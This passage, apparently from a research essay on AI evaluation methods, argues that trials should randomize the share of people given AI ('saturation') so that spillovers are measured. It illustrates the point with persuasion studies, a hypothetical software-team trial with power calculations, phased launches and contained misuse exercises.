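Personalized selfish advice reduced contributions by only 14 per cent, but it reduced the number of successful rounds by 46 per cent. Groups without AI contributed only slightly more than they needed, so a small reduction often made them fail. The effect of selfish advice lasted throughout the game, while that of cooperative advice faded after the first few rounds.

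A trial that gave selfish advice to only one player in each group could make the advice look beneficial. Suppose every player contributes the average amount for her condition. Five players without AI contribute a total of 31.5 tokens, just above the threshold of 30. If one player follows the personalized selfish advice, the total is 30.6, so the group still succeeds and she keeps almost one token more than the others. If two players follow it, the total falls to 29.7 and the group fails.

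Møller and colleagues avoided this error by randomizing whole groups, though their results don't show how much of the effect came from each player's own advice. Elections also have thresholds, so a shift of 0.2 points matters little in a landslide but could decide a very close race, if it changes votes and not just how warmly people feel about a candidate.

### The effect of a whole campaign

Researchers can sometimes measure a campaign's total effect without adding up individual contacts. In *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2015) used media markets that cross state borders to estimate that the 2012 US presidential campaigns raised turnout in heavily targeted states by 7 to 8 percentage points. Campaigns can therefore have a large total effect on turnout, but the study doesn't show how far they changed opinions. When both parties get their supporters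 to vote, turnout rises even if their effects on the result cancel out.

A similar comparison could measure the total effect of AI persuasion if campaigns used it much more in some places than in others. Without one, forecasts depend partly on judgement. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce even with widespread AI use, partly because most people will continue to follow little political news. The evidence that persuasive effects fade and that listeners are hard to recruit supports this prediction for campaigns that have to find their own audience.

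There is more reason to worry about companies that already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that the companies that build the models could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If half of all voters used a chatbot that moved them by only 1 point, average opinion would shift by 0.5 points, more than twice the net effect of the two rival campaigns in the example.

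## How could AI evaluations measure the effects of universal use?

To find out what happens when everyone has AI, researchers have to vary how many people have it. Few of the trials described so far did this, and current advice on running AI trials is mostly about stopping participants from affecting one another.

### Preventing spillovers or measuring them

In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who regarded spillovers as a threat to a trial, especially in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people swap tips. The practitioners suggested keeping users and the control group apart, for example by scheduling them at different times or recruiting them from different places. This helps prevent spillovers but doesn't measure them.

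Keeping AI users from influencing the control group makes sense in a trial that measures one person's gain. But as with the lone AI user among 100 job applicants, the trial can't show how the users would do if everyone else had AI too.

One of the practitioners wished that studies would distinguish how well people use AI now from how well they would use it a few years after a launch, and people making safety decisions often want to know the latter. Paskov and colleagues warn that readers apply results to "future, scaled, or system-level impacts" that the trials were not designed to measure.

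*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes only slightly further. It criticises earlier standards for neglecting spillovers and recommends randomizing whole groups where members may affect one another. A trial that does this can measure the effect of giving AI to an entire team, although the paper presents the method as a way to keep spillovers from distorting the comparison. None of its 33 guidelines is specifically about spillovers, and it comes closest to asking researchers to estimate them in an appendix, with the phrase "interference-aware estimands where applicable". Researchers could follow every guideline and still not learn how their result would change if more people had AI.

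### Has any AI trial randomized saturation?

No field trial of AI appears to have randomly assigned different saturations (shares of people given AI) to different groups. One may be under way, because AI trials are becoming more common. According to *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the think tank Center for Global Development, AI is on track to feature in one in five trials registered this year in two economics registries, up from one in thirty less than four years ago.

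The closest example is the Sichuan hospital trial by Chen and colleagues, which had only two saturations, zero and 50 per cent.

*AI Adoption Spillovers* (Balmori, Cristia and Talamas Marcos, 2026) is a registered trial planned to study whether students start using AI when they see others use it. It is not a saturation trial, though its title suggests one. At four technical high schools in Guanajuato, Mexico, students take computer-based tests in randomly assigned seats, and software records every screen. Two schools encourage AI use during the tests and two forbid it. A student near the back can see more screens than one near the front, so the researchers can test whether having more classmates in view makes her more likely to use AI.

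The lottery therefore varies how many classmates a student can see, not how many have AI, and the main outcome is whether the student uses AI. With at most 304 observations in the main analysis, Balmori and colleagues expect to detect a difference in AI use of about 15 percentage points between students who can see few classmates and those who can see many, if 30 per cent would use AI anyway. The results could help predict how fast saturation rises, but they would not show whether students learn more or less as it does.

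Another registered trial, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026), compares freelancers working alone or in teams, with and without AI. It can show whether AI helps teams more than individuals, but it has no condition in which only part of a team has AI.

Varying the share of users over time isn't enough to measure the effects of universal use. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed a Washington Post experiment that gave AI search answers to 29 per cent of 37,561 readers before the public launch. The share assigned to AI varied with the day readers joined, but readers who joined on different days were still part of one audience, not separate groups with different shares of AI users.

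The road experiment described earlier varied the number of AI agents among 20 commuters in a laboratory. A field trial could similarly vary the number of people who have AI.

### A trial of AI agents in software teams

Suppose several companies want to know what would happen if all their software engineers had a new AI agent. Researchers recruit teams of 12 engineers who review one another's code and have their own product. They randomly assign each team a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of its engineers get the agent. They draw the users separately from senior and junior staff. If four members of a team are senior, a 25 per cent share means one senior and two junior users. This keeps the mix of senior and junior users the same at every share.

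Everyone keeps the AI tools they already had, so the trial measures what the new agent adds. The trial lasts six months, and the researchers also collect data from the six months before it.

The main outcome is delivered work, meaning tasks that reach customers and don't have to be undone within a month. The researchers measure it in hours, using advance estimates of how long each task would take without the agent, so that engineers can't raise their score by splitting tasks up. They measure delivered work for users and non-users, along with the time each person spends reviewing other people's code. For the whole organization, they total the teams' delivered work and record faults, staff hours and the cost of running the agents. They also track waiting times for services that all the teams share, such as security checks, because a delay that affects every team equally wouldn't show up in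 a comparison between teams.

The analysis compares people by what they were assigned in the lottery, whether or not they used it, because an engineer who ignores the agent still has to review her colleagues' extra code. Teams without the agent are pure controls, so the researchers can estimate the global treatment effect within a team and the spillover effect on non-users. They can also measure the partial-equilibrium bias by subtracting the global effect from the gap between users and non-users in the mixed teams.

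Liu and colleagues also provide a test of the hypothesis that no untreated person does worse as saturation rises. If the data contradict this hypothesis, at least some non-users do worse, even if others gain and the average hardly changes.

### How many teams it would take

The required sample depends on how much output varies for reasons other than AI. Suppose that, after adjusting for past output, the standard deviation of an engineer's delivered work is 60 per cent of the average, and that differences between teams account for a tenth of the variance. The standard deviation of a team's average is then

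60% × √(0.1 + 0.9/12) ≈ 25%

With m teams at zero and m at 100 per cent, the standard error of the difference is 25% × √(2/m). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level, m must be about 99. It is sensible to design the trial to detect a gain smaller than 15 or 20 per cent, because the study of 718 software firms described earlier ruled out a rise of more than 12 per cent in completed tasks.

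If the researchers add 44 teams at each of the three middle shares, they need 330 teams and 3,960 engineers. The trial could then reliably detect effects of the following sizes:

| Comparison | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|
| Teams at 100% and teams at 0% | 10% |
| Users and non-users in the same mixed teams | 9% |
| Non-users in all mixed teams and engineers in teams at 0% | 11% |
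| Non-users in teams at 75% and engineers in teams at 0% | 18% |
| The partial-equilibrium bias | 13 points |

Smaller trials could find only large effects. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of AI and creative teamwork, planned for 30 teams in each condition, enough to detect a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. Here that would be about 19 per cent. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new claims about AI, which would raise the requirement from 330 teams to about 560.

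The assumption about variation may also be optimistic. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company trials, covering 4,867 developers in total, and estimated that an AI coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26 per cent. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 per cent. The new trial would need about 740 teams if the standard deviation were 90 per cent instead of 60. Companies should therefore calculate the variation from their own records before choosing a sample size.

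### What each pattern of results would mean

In the table of hypothetical results below, 100 is the average delivered work of engineers in teams without the agent.

| Pattern | Users at 25% and 75% | Non-users at 25% and 75% | Everyone at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 120, 120 | 100, 100 | 120 |
| Clogged reviews | 140, 118 | 100, 85 | 110 |
| Fixed workload | 127, 108 | 91, 77 | 100 |
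| Shared knowledge | 120, 120 | 105, 115 | 120 |
| Gains that need others to adopt | 102, 115 | 100, 100 | 125 |

Without interference, an ordinary trial would have given the right answer, and the company can decide by comparing the 20 per cent gain with the agent's cost.

In the row for clogged reviews, each user writes 40 per cent more code, but a team can review only 10 per cent more than before. Reviews keep up when 25 per cent of developers use agents but fall behind when 75 per cent do. The company should speed up reviews before it buys more agents.

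With a fixed workload, users finish tasks that their colleagues would otherwise have done. Delivered work stays at 100 whatever share of staff use the agent, so the agent is worth buying only if it saves staff time or improves quality.

When users share knowledge with non-users, an ordinary trial increasingly understates the agent's benefit as more people get it. When 75 per cent of people have the agent, the gap between users and non-users is only 5 points, although giving it to everyone raises output by 20 per cent. If the gains depend on others adopting the agent too, a company that tested it on a quarter of each team would probably abandon it, when it should have equipped whole teams.

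Real results would be harder to interpret. With 44 teams at 75 per cent, the trial might not detect the 15 per cent loss among non-users shown in the row for clogged reviews. Two patterns could also occur together and partly cancel out. The time spent on reviews and the number of tips passed on would then help to separate them.

### Using launches that will happen anyway

Companies often introduce AI in phases because they can't equip everyone at once. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered these launches a neglected and fairly cheap source of experimental variation. Paskov and colleagues list them as a way to study real users and adoption, but not as a way to address interference. Phased launches could also address interference if companies randomized the share of users in each office.

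A typical company trial does not compare offices with different shares of AI users. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial in early 2024 of an AI assistant for customer service staff at Alibaba. The trial covered 5,940 new staff, or 15.6 per cent of the official agents on the company's shopping platform Taobao. Only some of them got the assistant. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba gave it to all agents. The company went from low to full saturation overnight, which left no offices with a lower share of users for comparison.

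It could instead have divided its offices into four random sets and launched the assistant like this:

| Offices | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Set B | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Set C | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Set D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

In each of months 2 and 3, the company has offices at zero, 50 and 100 per cent. Comparing them within a month removes the influence of holidays, sales and anything else that affects all offices alike. Everyone has the assistant by month 5, so the main drawback is the delay.

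The order has to be random. Otherwise, offices with the keenest managers may go first, and the managers' enthusiasm may look like an effect of AI. Even with a random order, offices at 100 per cent have usually had the assistant for longer than offices at 50 per cent, so comparing them mixes the effect of wider use with the effect of more experience. The company can separate the two by moving some offices straight to 100 per cent and keeping others at 50 per cent for several months.

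Comparing an office with its own past is also risky because the effects of AI can outlast access to it. In the Sichuan trial, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to get a diagnostic test in the months afterwards.

Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, registered a study of a large technology firm that introduced AI tools to sales and support workers over several quarters. They ask whether performance improves because workers learn or because less productive workers leave. If the tools happened to reach a larger share of workers on some teams than on similar ones, the same records might also be used to measure how users affected their colleagues.

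### Contained exercises for misuse

Nobody can ethically give a dangerous AI system to a whole population and count the attacks. Researchers can, however, run exercises on simulated computer networks and randomize AI access on both sides. Suppose attackers try to break into 100 networks under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Networks broken into | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
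|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20 | 8 |
| Attackers with AI | 50 | 24 |

An ordinary uplift trial covers only the left-hand column and would find that AI leads to 30 more break-ins. When both sides have AI, there are only four more break-ins than when neither does.

The exercise should give attackers a budget of time and money, not a fixed number of attempts, so that they can attack more often if AI makes attacks faster or cheaper. Researchers could also vary the share of networks with AI defences and let attackers choose their targets. Attackers might move to the networks without AI defences. A comparison of protected and unprotected networks would then make the defences look very effective, even if the total number of break-ins didn't change.

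Researchers can safely test only parts of a biological attack. For example, they could ask people with and without AI to disguise orders for harmless DNA, and count how many orders get past screeners who use AI and screeners who don't. Such exercises can't show how many people would attempt a real attack, because the participants are asked to attack.

### Discussion groups for persuasion

A trial of universal persuasion shouldn't interfere with a real election. Researchers could use a policy question that isn't on any ballot, get participants' consent, and correct any false claims afterwards.

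For example, researchers could form online discussion groups of 20 people and have 0, 5, 10 or all 20 members talk to a chatbot beforehand. In some groups, all the chatbots would argue for the same side. In others, about half would argue for each side. The one-sided groups would show how far chatbots can move opinion unopposed, and comparing them with the mixed groups would show how much of that shift disappears when chatbots argue for both sides. The opinions of members who never talked to a chatbot would show whether its arguments spread. The researchers should survey everyone again a month later, since much of a conversation's effect fades.

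Strangers in an online group may influence each other less than friends do, so a second version could recruit people who already talk about politics together. Neither version would measure how news organizations or political parties respond to widespread AI persuasion.

### Simulated populations for AI agents

When the users being studied are AI agents, researchers can choose any share of agents and repeat the experiment hundreds of times. They could run a simulated market with agents in 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the places, and simple programs or people in the rest. The simulations should include agents from several companies, because copies of one model may all make the same choice, as many of the commuters on two roads did.

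The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using AI agents to try out a study before recruiting participants. Paskov and colleagues caution that agents may behave differently from people, so simulated results should guide the trial's design and not replace the trial. Researchers can use simulations to choose saturations. If simulated results change sharply between 60 and 80 per cent, researchers can put more of their real groups in that range.

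### What every trial could report

Even researchers who can't vary saturation could make their results much easier to interpret by reporting three things:

1. The saturation studied, as a share of everyone who could affect the outcome and not only of the sample, at the start and end of the trial.
2. The people outside the sample whom the treatment could affect, and whether the researchers measured the effect on them.
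3. The decision that the estimate can inform, such as one person's choice to use AI, a company's choice to buy it, or a government's choice to provide it to everyone.

The largest gain in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* shows why researchers need to be careful about saturation. About two-thirds of the 44,000 customers in that experiment had the chatbot, but the researchers estimate that treated customers were a small fraction of the platform's users. The chatbot covered the platform's own products, so independent sellers on the same site and rival platforms could both have lost sales. The result is therefore useful as a guide for the platform but not for the industry as a whole.

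This would take only a small change to existing standards. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template sentence for results, with blanks for the population, the AI access, the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. The template could also include "when a share p of [the people who affect the outcome] had AI".

### When there are no AI-free groups left

The most serious objection is that it may be too late to find people who don't use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a field experiment that sent researchers AI feedback on their manuscripts, describes its timing as a "rare window" before researchers widely adopted AI themselves. The feedback itself led more of them to use AI tools. CGD asks what a control group means when its members may be quietly adopting AI.

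If everyone in the comparison groups uses AI, researchers can no longer observe Y(0,0), the outcome in a world without it. But they can still measure the change from today's saturation, p₀, to universal use:

Y(1,1) − [p₀ × Y(1,p₀) + (1 − p₀) × Y(0,p₀)]

Researchers can measure the effects of universal use by giving AI to everybody in some groups and leaving other groups as they are. Where everyone already has an older model, researchers can vary the share of people in each group who get a newer one. This is the relevant comparison for most decisions about the future, because no government or company can choose to go back to a world where nobody has AI.

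Researchers who can't withhold a tool can randomly encourage people to use it. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, did this with an AI assistant for econometrics students at a Chilean university, where the rules didn't allow him to restrict access. He emailed a random third of the students about the assistant before their midterm exam. The emails raised reported use by 11 percentage points but did not improve grades. Before the final exam, he sent about half the students advice on using the assistant as a tutor, and their results improved by 0.21 standard deviations. He expected students to share the advice, so he asked whether they had and included their answers in the analysis.

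To study saturation, a university could encourage different shares of students in different classes to use AI. But this design would dilute any spillover, because encouragement changes only some students' use. If it raises use by only 11 percentage points, a spillover of 20 per cent at universal use would appear as a difference of only about 2 per cent between a fully encouraged class and one with no encouragement, which would take a very large sample to detect.

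A few places still have little AI use, at least for particular tasks. Chen and colleagues chose a hospital with mostly rural patients partly for this reason. But people who have hardly used AI may respond differently from those who use it every day, so results from such places need checking elsewhere.

### Changing models, few groups and cost

AI models also change before most trials end. CGD calculates that registered AI trials are planned to last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version available, or have every user switch to the new version on the same day. Switching everyone at once keeps comparisons between groups fair, but they then measure the effect of a changing tool.

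Some findings may still hold when a newer model is released. If reviews limit how fast a team works with an agent, they will probably still do so when the agent is slightly faster. But a model that can do the reviews would change the result, so companies should repeat the trial when AI becomes able to do another part of the job. They could keep the same teams and draw new shares for each major model, which would be quicker than recruiting again.

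CGD also suggests testing a cheaper or simpler version of an intervention, one that would be feasible at scale. This is especially useful for studying universal use, because the most expensive agent may never reach everyone.

With too few groups, a five-share design leaves too few at each share. Researchers with 20 teams would do better to put ten at zero and ten at 100 per cent, although they would learn little about partial adoption. Randomizing individuals would give more statistical power, as Mata and colleagues calculated for their chatbot. But for studying universal use, an imprecise estimate of its effect is often more useful than a precise estimate of a different effect, provided that researchers report how imprecise it is.

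A saturation trial is demanding but feasible for large companies. Under the assumptions above, an ordinary trial that gave the agent to half of each team would need about 1,000 engineers to detect a 10 per cent difference between users and non-users. The saturation trial needs nearly four times as many. That is still fewer than the 4,867 developers in the three company trials that Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed, and the saturation trial withholds the agent from half the engineers, just as an ordinary trial does. A company about to buy agents for 50,000 employees could easily save more than the trial costs by discovering that its reviewers are the bottleneck.

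### Effects that cross every border

Comparing teams can't measure an effect that reaches all of them, such as a worldwide fall in the price of software. To account for such effects, researchers need to combine trials with market data and economic models. CGD recommends that research teams include people who know how to use results from individuals in models of the whole economy. A saturation trial gives these modellers better information than an ordinary trial, because it shows how much of the users' gain remains once their colleagues have AI too. The modellers still have to estimate how customers, competitors and wages would respond.
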